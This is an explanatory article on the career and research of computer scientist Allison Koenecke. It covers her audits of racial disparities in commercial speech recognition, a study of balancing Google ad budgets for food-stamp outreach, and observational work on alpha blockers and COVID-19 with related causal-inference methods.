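# Allison Koenecke: career and research from Stanford to Cornell

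## Education, appointments and honours

Allison Koenecke is an American computer scientist and an assistant professor of information science at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City. She measures how well automated services work for different groups of people, for example by testing whether speech-to-text software makes more mistakes with Black speakers than with white ones. She also develops statistical methods for estimating the effects of medical treatments, including when the only evidence comes from the records of patients who happened to take them. In an interview with Sen and Fröhling (2023) for *Expert Insights into Fairness Issues in Computational Social Science Research*, she grouped both lines of work under fairness, one in online services and the other in public health. She told them that much of her inspiration "comes from thinking about what worries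 me".

### Career

Koenecke earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics, with a minor in economics, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2014. She then spent a few years in economic consulting, at NERA according to her Bluesky profile (Koenecke, 2025). The work left her wanting to do something of more social benefit, according to *Researching algorithmic fairness and causal inference in public health with Allison Koenecke* (2021), an interview write-up from WiDS Worldwide, an organisation for women in data science. She had kept open the option of returning to academia by staying in touch with her professors and continuing to do research while she worked.

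Koenecke received her PhD from Stanford's Institute for Computational and Mathematical Engineering in 2021. For her thesis, *Fairness in algorithmic services*, she tested commercial speech recognition for racial disparities and worked out how an advertiser of food stamps might divide a budget between English and Spanish speakers. She then held a postdoctoral post in the machine learning and statistics group at Microsoft Research New England. She joined Cornell's information science faculty in 2022, at first on the main campus in Ithaca, and Cornell announced her move to its New York campus in October 2025.

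She stayed in universities partly for practical reasons. Researchers who criticise large technology companies from inside one may run into obstacles, she told WiDS Worldwide, and outsiders may not see them as neutral. She thought work at a government think tank would have less reach. The people were also a large part of her decision. Koenecke had ties to industry herself. She gave the interview while working at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft was one of the five companies whose speech software she had tested for her thesis. One of her advisers worked for Google, another of the five. The speech results, which named all five companies, were published before she joined Microsoft.

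### Advisers and early papers

Short biographies of Koenecke differ on who supervised her doctorate. Some list only the economist Susan Athey, some add Sharad Goel, and at least one also includes Hal Varian. Stanford's catalogue entry for the thesis lists Athey and Goel as degree supervisors and Varian as a member of the degree committee, but it also credits all three as thesis advisers, which explains the discrepancy.

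Athey, of Stanford's business school, studies online markets and adapts machine learning to questions of cause and effect, such as which people a treatment helps. Goel, who was at Stanford during Koenecke's doctorate and later moved to Harvard, applies statistics to public policy, with much of his work on policing and the courts. Varian, then Google's chief economist, was known for his work in microeconomics and the economics of information. At Google he worked on advertising auctions.

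The dblp bibliography page *Allison Koenecke* lists Goel as a co-author of her speech recognition and food-stamp papers, and Athey as a co-author of a 2021 paper on estimating treatment effects from separate data sets. With Varian she wrote a 2020 paper on synthetic data, artificial data sets that economists can publish in place of confidential ones. Two papers from 2019 have little to do with fairness. In one, she and Amita Gajewar trained neural networks for financial forecasting by "curriculum learning", in which the network gets its training examples in a deliberate order, typically easy ones first. In the other, she and Jordi Feliu-Fabà estimated Twitter users' opinions on climate change when only a few tweets were labelled for training. Koenecke says her fairness work began with the speech recognition study, which she and her co-authors modelled on Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's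 2018 test of how well computer vision systems handled faces of different genders and skin colours.

### Honours and grants

In 2020 Koenecke took part in Rising Stars in Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, an annual workshop that aims to bring more women into academic careers in those fields. Berkeley hosted it online that year. Andrew Masuda, reporting on three participants from the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote that the organisers invited 150 women and looked for academic excellence, interest in a faculty career and a commitment to equity and inclusion.

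Forbes named Koenecke in the Science category of its 30 Under 30 list for 2023. Accounts date the award to either 2022 or 2023 because Forbes published the list on 29 November 2022, the day before Brown University announced its own winner in *Welch named to Forbes 30 under 30 list* (2022). Forbes chose 600 people in twenty categories from 12,000 nominees, according to The Stanford Daily's *66 Stanford affiliates honored on 2023 Forbes 30 under 30 List* (2022), which mistakenly gives Koenecke's Stanford degree as a bachelor's. *28 MIT Trailblazers Celebrated in Forbes 30 Under 30 List*, in the alumni publication Slice of MIT, describes the work that earned her the honour as correcting bias in algorithms and highlights her findings on speech recognition and Black users.

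In 2025 Koenecke won a Sloan Research Fellowship, which goes to early-career researchers in the United States and Canada for their accomplishments, creativity and potential to lead their fields. Scientists nominate more than 1,000 colleagues a year, and panels of senior scholars choose the fellows (Sloan Foundation, *2025 Sloan Research Fellows Announced*, 2025). The Sloan Foundation's *2025 Sloan Research Fellows* (2025) lists her among 126 fellows, 22 of them in computer science. Each receives $75,000 for research over two years.

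A biography accompanying her online talk *Auditing Automated Speech Recognition Systems for Disparities* lists, without dates, three grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and a Faculty of the Year award for diversity, equity, inclusion and belonging from Cornell's college of computing and information science. NSF award 2416996 supported *Automate or Assist?* (Wen-Yi, Adamson and colleagues, 2024), a paper she co-wrote with death-penalty lawyers on finding gender-biased language in the capital trials of women. The NSF's entry for the paper doesn't include the grant holder's name, so it is unclear whether this award is one of her three.

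### Ideas behind the research

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated systems treat groups of people equitably, and of what "equitably" should mean. Goel has worked at length on the second question. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, uses screening for Type 2 diabetes as its example. A test takes the patient's time and money, so it is worth having only above a certain risk, which the researchers put at 1.5%. They fitted risk models to survey data on 18,000 American adults and worked out the effects of three popular fairness rules.

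Without a patient's race or ethnicity, the model underestimates diabetes risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimates it for white patients. A 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 gets a risk estimate of 1.15% and no test, though close to 2% of Asian patients with that estimate have diabetes. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test, and about 9% of white patients would get one that was not worthwhile.

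Another rule requires equal rates of screening. With race in the model, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients have a risk above 1.5%. To screen the riskiest 85% of each group, doctors would have to set the threshold at about 2.5% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients, which again denies tests to some people who would benefit and gives them to some who would not. A third rule requires equal error rates, meaning here that screening misses the same share of the people with diabetes in each group. It leads to almost the same thresholds (2.5% and 0.9%) and the same harm. The argument depends on counting benefit patient by patient. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that there may still be good reasons to keep race out of medicine, such as to avoid encouraging the belief that racial differences are biological destiny.

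A limited budget makes the choice harder still. In a simulation in the same paper, a city has $10,000 for free rides to court, and its Black residents live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. If the city maximises attendance, 730 more people get to court and about 30% of the rides go to Black residents. If it gives them half of the rides, 710 more people get to court. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues think neither policy is the correct one, because the choice depends on how much attendance one would give up for a more even split. Koenecke made a similar point to Sen and Fröhling. She said that the competing definitions of fairness are all valid, that people have to make a personal choice among them, and that even experts often disagree. She added that her Cornell colleague Nikhil Garg wants researchers to work on increasing how much there is to share, as well as on sharing it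 fairly.

An audit is a test, often by outsiders, that compares a system's results across groups. The US housing department pioneered the method in the 1970s to study the treatment of minority home buyers and renters, according to *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in a textbook that Koenecke recommends. In a famous later audit, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with pairs of invented résumés that were identical except for the name. Names like Emily and Greg drew 50% more callbacks than names like Lakisha and Jamal.

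It is difficult to hold everything but race constant. Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent pairs of testers to bargain for cars, with matching ages, education, clothes and scripts, and Black men got final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. The researchers did not change the testers' accents. Accents are difficult to change, and one can also argue that an accent is part of what people understand by race, so removing it would remove some of the discrimination the study was looking for. This matters for speech recognition because the software has to handle the way people talk. Barocas and colleagues also warn that a system that passes one test of fairness may still be unfair by another.

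Causal inference methods estimate what a treatment or policy changes, as opposed to what merely occurs alongside it. The same chapter gives a hypothetical example in which some of the ten journals in a field start hiding authors' names from reviewers, each in a different year. The share of papers by women rises at each of these journals just after it switches, but doesn't change at the journals that never switch. Comparing before with after, and the journals that switched with those that did not, gives fair evidence that hiding the names caused the increase. The comparison would mislead if each switch had coincided with the arrival of a new editor who was also encouraging women to submit.

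The propensity score helps when nobody has run an experiment. It is the estimated probability that a person or item belongs to one of two groups, given its measured characteristics. Take 200 imaginary patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly, whose doctors tend to save a drug for the severe cases:

| Illness | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Went without | Of these, recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
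| Severe | 80 | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| Mild | 20 | 18 | 80 | 64 |
| All | 100 | 58 | 100 | 72 |

Severe patients recovered more often with the drug (50% against 40%), and so did mild patients (90% against 80%). The drug looks harmful in the bottom row because the people who took it were sicker to begin with, so they did worse overall.

Here the propensity score, the chance of getting the drug, is 0.8 for a severe patient and 0.2 for a mild one. A researcher can match each person who took the drug with someone who has the same score and did not. Or the researcher can weight each patient by one divided by the probability of being in the group that patient ended up in. A severe patient had only a 0.2 chance of going without the drug, so each of the 20 who did counts five times, and each of the 80 who took it counts 1.25 times. The weights are reversed for mild patients. Each group then represents 100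 severe and 100 mild patients. Recovery is 70% with the drug and 60% without, so the drug's average effect is ten percentage points.

A score is hardly necessary with only two kinds of patient, but it becomes useful when people differ in age, sex and dozens of diagnoses, because it reduces all of these to a single number for comparing them. Koenecke has used it on patients' records and on recordings of speech, where the two groups are Black and white speakers. The score can balance only measured differences. If the doctors had also given the drug more often to patients with family at home to look after them, and nobody had recorded this, the drug's estimated effect would still include some of the benefit of the family's care, even after weighting.

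## Doctoral studies of fairness: speech recognition and food-stamp advertising

### The 2020 audit of speech recognition

Voice assistants, automatic captions and medical dictation all depend on automated speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested whether the ASR systems of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft worked as well for Black Americans as for white ones. Their paper, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Koenecke's nine co-authors included Goel and two Stanford linguists, Dan Jurafsky and John Rickford. Rickford had earlier catalogued the features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English that many African Americans speak and that has its own regular grammar and pronunciation. Later papers often call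 it African American English.

The team used existing interview recordings. Those of Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a collection of interviews by linguists. These speakers lived in Washington, DC, in Rochester, New York, or in Princeville, a rural and almost entirely African American community in North Carolina. The recordings of white speakers, who lived in Sacramento or Humboldt County, came from a similar collection, Voices of California. The researchers extracted snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee talks.

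Speech recognition software tends to do somewhat worse with men than with women, and age also matters, so a group with more men could get worse results for reasons unrelated to race. To account for this, the team matched snippets from Black and white speakers on a propensity score, based on the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length, and dropped those without a match. That left 2,141 snippets from 73 Black speakers and 2,141 from 42 white speakers, 19.8 hours of audio in all. The matching did not balance region or recording equipment, and critics later raised both issues.

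The measure of accuracy was the word error rate (WER), which compares the machine's transcript with a human one:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced with a wrong one, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the human transcript. Suppose someone says "she told him that the bus was late again today" and the software produces "she sold him the bus was very late again today". It replaced one word (told), dropped one (that) and added one (very). The sentence has ten words, so the WER is 3/10, or 0.3. Every word counts the same, so dropping "that" raises the WER as much as dropping "not" would.

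The average word error rate across the five systems was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft had the lowest rates (0.27 and 0.15) and Apple the highest (0.45 and 0.23), perhaps because Apple's system transcribed speech as it came in, while the others seemed to transcribe only after receiving the whole snippet. Black men had the highest error rate, at 0.41, compared with 0.30 for Black women, 0.21 for white men and 0.17 for white women. These figures describe the services as they were before the paper came out in March 2020.

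The gap looks even wider among the worst transcripts. The WER was above 0.5 for 23% of Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of white speakers' snippets. Koenecke and colleagues suggest treating such transcripts as unusable, which may be too strict for some purposes. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, looked at 766 CORAAL utterances that OpenAI's Whisper had transcribed with a WER above 0.8. By a computed measure of similarity, 247 of the transcripts were still at least moderately close in meaning to what the speaker had said.

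### Whose transcript is right?

The WER counts every disagreement with the human transcript as a software error, even when the human made the mistake. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, found this problem when they tried to repeat the audit in India with 112 students who spoke English as a second language. Software from Amazon, Google and Microsoft seemed to do much worse with rural students than with urban ones. But the hired transcribers, who were also urban, had corrected the rural students' grammar despite instructions not to, while the software kept closer to what the students said. The gap disappeared once the researchers fixed the transcripts.

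A transcriber who tidied up AAVE grammar would produce the same kind of false error, and only for Black speakers. This is less likely in the American audit because researchers familiar with AAVE made the CORAAL transcripts and checked them in several passes. Even so, transcripts of the same speech vary. For *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024) ordered three more professional transcripts of ten hours of CORAAL. The human versions differed from one another by WERs of 10% to 20%, and the software's WER rose or fell by 5% depending on which version was the reference. This variation is a reason to distrust small differences between systems, but it is too small to explain a gap of 16 percentage points.

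### Region, dialect and recording quality

All the Black speakers lived in the East and all the white speakers in California, so part of the gap might be regional. The results varied a lot from place to place:

| Interview site | Speakers | Median WER | Average dialect density | Recording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Princeville | 21 Black | 0.38 | 0.19 | Cassette, 2004 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 0.31 | 0.088 | Digital, 2016 |
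| Rochester | 13 Black | 0.20 | 0.047 | Digital, 2016 |
| Sacramento | 17 white | 0.18 | Not measured | Digital, 2014 |
| Humboldt County | 25 white | 0.15 | Not measured | Digital, 2017 |

Dialect density is the number of AAVE features in a snippet divided by the number of words. A linguist counted the features in 150 snippets, 50 from each of the three eastern sites. One Princeville speaker said, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name". The sentence has 13 words and five features, including "done" for a completed action and the missing plural on "name", so its density is 0.38.

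Koenecke and colleagues gave two reasons for thinking that AAVE, not region, caused the gap. The first was that errors rose with dialect density, and in Rochester, where people used few AAVE features, the software did nearly as well as in California. The second was that Sacramento and Humboldt County had similar error rates, though one is a state capital and the other is rural. The second reason is weaker, since error rates in two California places are poor evidence of how white people in North Carolina would have fared. The researchers hoped that someone would compare Black and white speakers from the same region.

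Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, compared CORAAL speakers with white speakers from six dialect regions of the United States. Across four models the racial gap averaged 12.5 percentage points, while the largest difference between regions within either group was 7 points. However, the white speakers were recorded in a sound-insulated booth. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, kept region and recording conditions constant by using people from Washington State reading word lists. The average WER over four commercial systems was 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, though IBM's system had the same rate for both. Each group had only four speakers and the systems date from 2022, so the exact size of this gap means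 little. Together, though, the two studies make it hard to attribute the whole gap to region.

Recording quality is a more serious objection. Li and colleagues noticed that the Princeville interviews were recorded on tape, and that residents of the same place had also been interviewed for a professionally made documentary. Whisper's WER was 56% on the CORAAL recordings and 29% on 316 utterances from the film. The people in the film may also have spoken more carefully, but a difference this large suggests that the tapes matter. Because Princeville has both the densest dialect and the worst recordings, the two effects can't be separated in its results, which may exaggerate the link between dialect and errors. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general hazard of the field, since the recording channel can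 be a proxy for a demographic group.

Koenecke and colleagues had disclosed that some interviews were recorded on cassette and thought this unlikely to affect their main results. The Washington interviews support their finding of a gap, because they were recorded digitally and still had a median word error rate of 0.31, far above either Californian site. Without Princeville, though, the average gap would probably have been smaller.

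### The search for a cause

Speech recognisers at the time generally had two main parts, an acoustic model trained on audio and a language model trained on text to estimate which word is likely to come next. Koenecke and colleagues tried to find out which part was failing, although they could not see inside any of the five systems.

They first checked vocabulary, since a system can't transcribe a word it doesn't have. They listed every word each system had produced in its transcripts and measured how much of the interviewees' speech the list covered. Google's list covered 98.7% of the words Black speakers used and 98.6% of those white speakers used. The other systems' coverage was similar, so missing words could not explain the gap.

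Next they looked at how well language models predict the two groups' sentences. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of words the model treats as plausible at each step. To calculate it, one averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next, reverses the sign and takes the exponential. If a model gives every correct word a probability of 1/50, its perplexity is 50. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The companies' own models were not available, so the team used three public ones. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a perplexity of 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers, and the other two models also predicted Black speakers' words better.

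This is odd, because the same models handled AAVE grammar badly. AAVE speakers can leave out "is" or "are", which linguists call copula absence. GPT-2's perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". The Black speakers' smaller vocabulary in the recordings (5,651 different words against 6,280) partly explains the result, because it makes the next word easier to guess. The rarity of grammatical features may also have contributed. The 150 hand-coded snippets averaged 47 words, 3.5 pronunciation features and only 0.5 grammatical features.

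Finally, the researchers found 206 pairs of short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said word for word. The gap remained, with an average WER across the five systems of about 0.19 for Black speakers and 0.10 for white speakers. Microsoft's rates were 0.13 and 0.07, and Apple's were 0.28 and 0.12. Because the words were identical but the sound differed, including pronunciation, rhythm and pitch, the researchers concluded that the problem lay mainly in the acoustic models. The phrases came from the same interviews as the rest of the data, though, so differences in recording quality could also have contributed.

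The test is also limited because phrases that white Californians also say seldom contain AAVE grammar. It shows that sound alone can produce a gap, but it can't rule out an effect of grammar. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, tested that effect with five models and 10,036 CORAAL utterances. Leaving out "is" or "are" raised the error rate of the whole utterance, while shortening the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test", mostly harmed only the transcription of that word. Nonstandard grammar therefore does cause errors, even if it occurs too seldom to account for much of the 2020 average.

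Koenecke and colleagues thought the acoustic models probably failed because their training data included too little audio from Black speakers. They did not test this, which would have meant inspecting the companies' data or training a system on more such audio. Later researchers have tried the second approach. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes a recogniser whose relative disparity fell by 38.9% after its developers trained it further on recordings selected by a dialect classifier. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) also trained on Black speech, which narrowed a gap between Black and white tutors but did not close it.

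When Li and colleagues trained Whisper further on CORAAL, its average WER fell from 34% to 27% on that corpus but rose from 29% to 82% on the Princeville documentary. Gaps in the training audio are probably part of the cause, but adding more audio has not fully solved the problem.

### Newer systems

Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2020, but most recent tests still find a racial gap. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine openly available models on recordings of Americans reading the same prompts. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a WER of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. This gap is much smaller in percentage points than the one in the 2020 audit, but larger as a ratio, about three to one instead of two to one. Neither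 comparison is exact, because reading aloud is easier to transcribe than conversation. With the largest version of Whisper, the rates were 10.2% and 9.4%, close enough that the difference could be chance. Ginjala and colleagues found no sign that building recognisers on large language models worsens the racial gap. Some people had feared it would, because those models learn mostly from standard written English.

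Scale alone does not seem to close the gap. Mojarad and Tang found that larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but the harm from each AAVE feature did not consistently shrink. In *Connecting the Dots* (2026), Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues studied 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and found that the gap between standard and minority accents had clearly narrowed on only two of eight data sets. Most of the speakers had learned English as a second language, so this is indirect evidence about AAVE. None of these tests repeats the 2020 audit on the five companies' current services, and the size of the gap there remains uncertain.

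### Google ads for food stamps

Improving speech recognition for Black speakers need not make it worse for anyone else, but with a fixed advertising budget, money spent on reaching one group cannot be spent on another. Koenecke studied such a case with Goel, Robb Willer of Stanford and Eric Giannella of the non-profit Code for America in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (2023).

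Code for America runs GetCalFresh, a website that helps Californians apply for food stamps, now officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program. The site finds many of its applicants through Google search ads. In San Diego County, 23% of adults below the poverty line speak mainly Spanish, but under Google's default settings, Spanish speakers submitted only about 7% of the applications that came through the ads.

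In autumn 2020 the researchers ran separate English and Spanish campaigns there, switching between them every four hours so that GetCalFresh would not bid against itself. Under a Google setting designed to get the most applications for the money, each application cost 3.8 times as much through Spanish ads as through English ones. Under a setting that targets a fixed price per application, it cost 1.4 times as much. The researchers suspected that too few people were searching in Spanish. Google might also have been misjudging the quality of Spanish ads or setting their minimum prices too high, but the researchers could not check this from outside the company.

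In an invented example of the trade-off, an advertiser has $300. Each English-speaking applicant costs $10 and each Spanish-speaking applicant costs $30. A quarter of the people who qualify speak Spanish.

| Spent on English ads | Spent on Spanish ads | English speakers enrolled | Spanish speakers enrolled | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $300 | $0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| $210 | $90 | 21 | 3 | 24 |
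| $150 | $150 | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Only the last row gives Spanish speakers their quarter of the places, and ten fewer people get food stamps.

The real figures were less stark, because each campaign also brought in some speakers of the other language. The researchers estimated that GetCalFresh's daily budget of about $400 would yield 36 English-speaking and 3 Spanish-speaking applicants if it all went on English ads, and 7 and 13 if it all went on Spanish ads. By the same arithmetic, reaching 23% Spanish speakers would take roughly two-fifths of the budget and cut the daily total from 39 to 31. (The paper describes this setting as six English speakers for one Spanish speaker, but these numbers work out at about three for one.)

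### What the public preferred

To find out which split people would choose, the researchers surveyed Democrats and Republicans online, of whom 1,532 passed the attention and comprehension checks. They told everyone about the 23% figure and then asked them to compare every pair of six possible budget splits. The researchers randomly assigned the costs each person saw. For 626 people, Spanish speakers cost more to reach, as they had in the experiments, at either three or six times the price of English speakers. The rest saw hypothetical scenarios in which the costs were equal or English speakers cost more.

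After adjusting the results to match the American population, Koenecke and colleagues estimated that 26% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans preferred the split with the most applicants when the ratio was three to one. At six to one, the shares were 27% and 48%. Most people in both parties would therefore give up at least some enrolment to reach more Spanish speakers. Support for this trade-off was much wider than for affirmative action at work, which 56% of the Democrats and 12% of the Republicans in the survey favoured.

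When the only choice was between the most applicants and equal reach, meaning a 23% Spanish-speaking share, 58% of Republicans chose the most applicants at six to one. Some of them may have cared about language more than efficiency, because Republicans were still the group most inclined to maximise the number of English speakers in the scenarios where English speakers cost more.

The public's preference also depended partly on how the choice was presented. When asked whether they would rather recruit one Spanish speaker or several English speakers, most people in both parties chose the English speakers. The researchers reasonably consider this question a poor guide to policy because it leaves out the intermediate splits that many respondents liked best. *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs* (2023) similarly concludes that people tend to judge public programmes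 intuitively, without explicitly weighing one goal against another, and that how they get their information is likely to affect their judgment.

A survey like this can show that the public would tolerate a less efficient campaign, and roughly how much less efficient, but it can't establish that the result is fair. A majority may back an unfair division, especially when it has nothing at stake, and few of these respondents were likely to lose food stamps whichever option they picked. The researchers lacked the money to run the survey in Spanish or to seek out food-stamp recipients, and they accept that the people most affected should have a particular say. They also warn that respondents may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, or simply sided with the smaller group.

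GetCalFresh acted on the findings by moving more of its Google budget to Spanish ads, aiming roughly for Spanish speakers' share of the people in poverty. Koenecke later returned to the method with Isabel Corpus, a colleague at Cornell. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), they worked with a state agency whose Google ads for small-business help were reaching more men than women. Dividing the budget between ads aimed at men and ads aimed at women would have corrected this, but it would have missed everyone whose gender Google had not guessed. Corpus and Koenecke included these users in the split, which reduced the imbalance at a lower cost than targeting men and women alone.

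## Causal inference: a COVID-19 drug hypothesis, separate data sets and stopping trials early

In spring 2020, while a doctoral student, Koenecke joined a group of doctors and statisticians who thought that alpha blockers might prevent deaths from COVID-19. These cheap, familiar drugs lower blood pressure, and many older men take them for an enlarged prostate. The group included Koenecke's adviser, Susan Athey; Ruoxuan Xiong, then also at Stanford; and Joshua Vogelstein and Michael Powell of Johns Hopkins University. Chetan Bettegowda of Johns Hopkins led it, according to Ludwig Cancer Research. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* published the proposal as a letter on 30 April 2020.

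In some patients with severe COVID-19, the immune system overreacts and damages the lungs and other organs. Immune cells release signaling proteins called cytokines, which normally step up the response to an infection and later calm it down. In a "cytokine storm", the cells release far too many. Catecholamines, hormones such as adrenaline, make this worse by acting on immune cells through alpha-1 receptors in a self-amplifying loop. Alpha blockers occupy those receptors and might break the loop. In mice, the alpha blocker prazosin protected against the storm at doses that doctors already prescribe, but beta blockers, which act on a different receptor for the same hormones, did not. The drug would have to be given before the storm began, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Researchers Urge Clinical Trial of Blood Pressure Drug to Prevent Lethal Complication* (2020).

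### The database study

In *Alpha-1 adrenergic receptor antagonists to prevent hyperinflammation and death*, Koenecke, Powell and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of this protection in records from before the pandemic. Many men had been taking alpha blockers for prostate problems when they went into hospital with a lung illness. If the hypothesis was right, they should have been less likely than men not taking the drugs to end up on a ventilator or die.

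The main analysis covered 18,547 men with acute respiratory distress, 12,463 of them in the American insurance database MarketScan and 6,084 in another, Optum. The men were aged 45 to 85, though MarketScan only covers people up to 65. A man counted as exposed if his alpha blocker prescriptions covered at least six of the twelve months before admission, and as unexposed if he had none in that year. The researchers left out everyone in between. They estimated each man's propensity score from his age, the year, his recent hospital and outpatient visits and seven conditions, including heart failure, diabetes and cancer. They then dropped men with extreme scores and weighted the rest to make the two groups comparable.

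Men on alpha blockers had lower odds of going on a ventilator and then dying, with an odds ratio of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.99), where 1 would mean no difference. The paper also reports a 34% reduction in risk, which is more than an odds ratio of 0.70 can imply. The researchers pooled the two measures separately, and the odds ratio is the safer one to quote. Among 338,674 men with pneumonia in the same databases, the effect was smaller but estimated much more precisely, with an odds ratio of 0.86 (0.82 to 0.91). Results from a Swedish register of pneumonia patients were in the same direction, but the register rarely recorded ventilation, so the researchers analysed deaths there and kept the result separate.

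Men who take alpha blockers may differ from other men in ways that insurance claims don't record. A man who keeps up a prescription for six months may also look after his health better in general, which alone could make him more likely to survive. Koenecke and colleagues studied older men largely to reduce this problem, because an enlarged prostate has no clinical connection with the lungs. They also checked how often the men had gone into hospital in the months before the illness, and found that the two groups' health had been declining similarly. The results held up when they matched each user with five similar non-users, changed the definition of exposure or excluded men who also took one of the 12 most common other drugs.

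A comparison of two alpha blockers also fits the hypothesis. Tamsulosin, the most common one in the United States, mainly blocks two of the three types of alpha-1 receptor, while doxazosin blocks all three. If the drugs work by interrupting catecholamine signals, doxazosin should have a stronger effect, and in the pneumonia patients its effect was about twice as strong. But doctors often prescribe doxazosin for blood pressure, so the patients who take it may differ from those who take tamsulosin.

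The researchers also calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the results. To account for the whole effect in acute respiratory distress, it would need an odds ratio of at least 2.2 with both alpha-blocker use and the outcome. For pneumonia, the figure was 1.6. A weaker factor, with odds ratios of 1.1 for acute respiratory distress and 1.4 for pneumonia, would be enough to make the confidence intervals include no effect. Even a slight hidden difference between the groups could therefore undermine the main result.

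### Later studies and trials

Records of COVID-19 patients soon became available. *The Association Between Alpha-1 Adrenergic Receptor Antagonists and In-Hospital Mortality* (Rose, Graham and colleagues, 2021), which Koenecke co-wrote, reports an odds ratio for death in hospital of 0.73 (0.63 to 0.85) among US veterans taking the drugs. For doxazosin alone the odds ratio was 0.23, but the interval (0.03 to 0.94) is too wide to estimate the size of the effect precisely. *Association of α1-Blocker Receipt With 30-Day Mortality and Risk of Intensive Care Unit Admission* (Thomsen, Christiansen and colleagues, 2021), whose co-authors included Athey and Vogelstein, followed 528,467 adults hospitalized in Denmark with influenza or pneumonia. Those on alpha blockers had a 14% lower relative risk of dying within 30 days. *Inpatient Administration of Alpha-1-Adrenergic Receptor Blocking Agents Reduces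 Mortality in Male COVID-19 Patients* reports a benefit from doses given in hospital.

So many similar results make chance an unlikely explanation. They do less to rule out bias, because a habit or trait associated with taking alpha blockers could affect the results in every country. However, *International cohort study indicates no association between alpha-1 blockers and susceptibility to COVID-19*, which looked at men with enlarged prostates, found no significant link between alpha blockers and the risk of being diagnosed with COVID-19, going into hospital with it or needing intensive treatment there. The results on hospital admission and intensive treatment count against the hypothesis, which is about how ill people become once they have the disease.

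Only a randomised trial could settle the matter, and Johns Hopkins started one on 12 May 2020. Under the plan described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Prazosin to Prevent COVID-19 (PREVENT-COVID Trial)*, doctors would assign hospital patients who did not yet need much oxygen to either 28 days of prazosin or standard care, and follow them for 60 days. The trial had enrolled only five people when it ended in March 2022, according to the ClinicalTrials.gov record, far too few to show whether the drug worked. The review *α1-Adrenergic Receptors* attributes the halt to a lack of recruits. An early appeal for patient data on a research forum, *Alpha-1 blocker as potential prophylaxis against ARDS*, had already attributed slow recruitment to the number of COVID-19 trials running at once.

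Other researchers planned trials of doxazosin. Reis, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Trial Protocol COVID19_AMB_Brazil_2*, included it in a placebo-controlled study of people with mild COVID-19 and a high risk of complications. Johns Hopkins registered another trial in India, MedPath's *Doxazosin to Prevent Severe COVID-19 (CALM-COVID Trial)*. The protocol and registration show only that researchers intended to test the drug. All the favourable results in people described here are observational, so they justify a trial but not prescribing doxazosin for COVID-19.

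### One effect from separate data sets

The licences for MarketScan and Optum did not let the researchers merge the two sets of records, so they had analysed each database separately and averaged the results. In *Federated Causal Inference in Heterogeneous Observational Data*, first posted in 2021, Xiong, Koenecke and colleagues (2023) developed a way to combine separate results so that, with enough patients, the answer matches the one merged records would give. In this approach, called federated inference, each site shares summary statistics but not individual records. The other co-authors were Powell, Vogelstein, Athey and Zhu Shen.

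Write Y(1) for a patient's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) for the same patient's outcome without it. Nobody ever sees both. The average treatment effect at site k, written τ_k, is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over the patients there. Estimating it from ordinary records takes two assumptions, where X is a patient's recorded characteristics, W is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, and e(X) is the propensity score:

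- Unconfoundedness: {Y(0), Y(1)} ⊥ W | X. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, getting the treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it.
- Overlap: η < e(X) < 1 − η, for some η above zero. Every kind of patient has a real chance of being treated and a real chance of not being treated.

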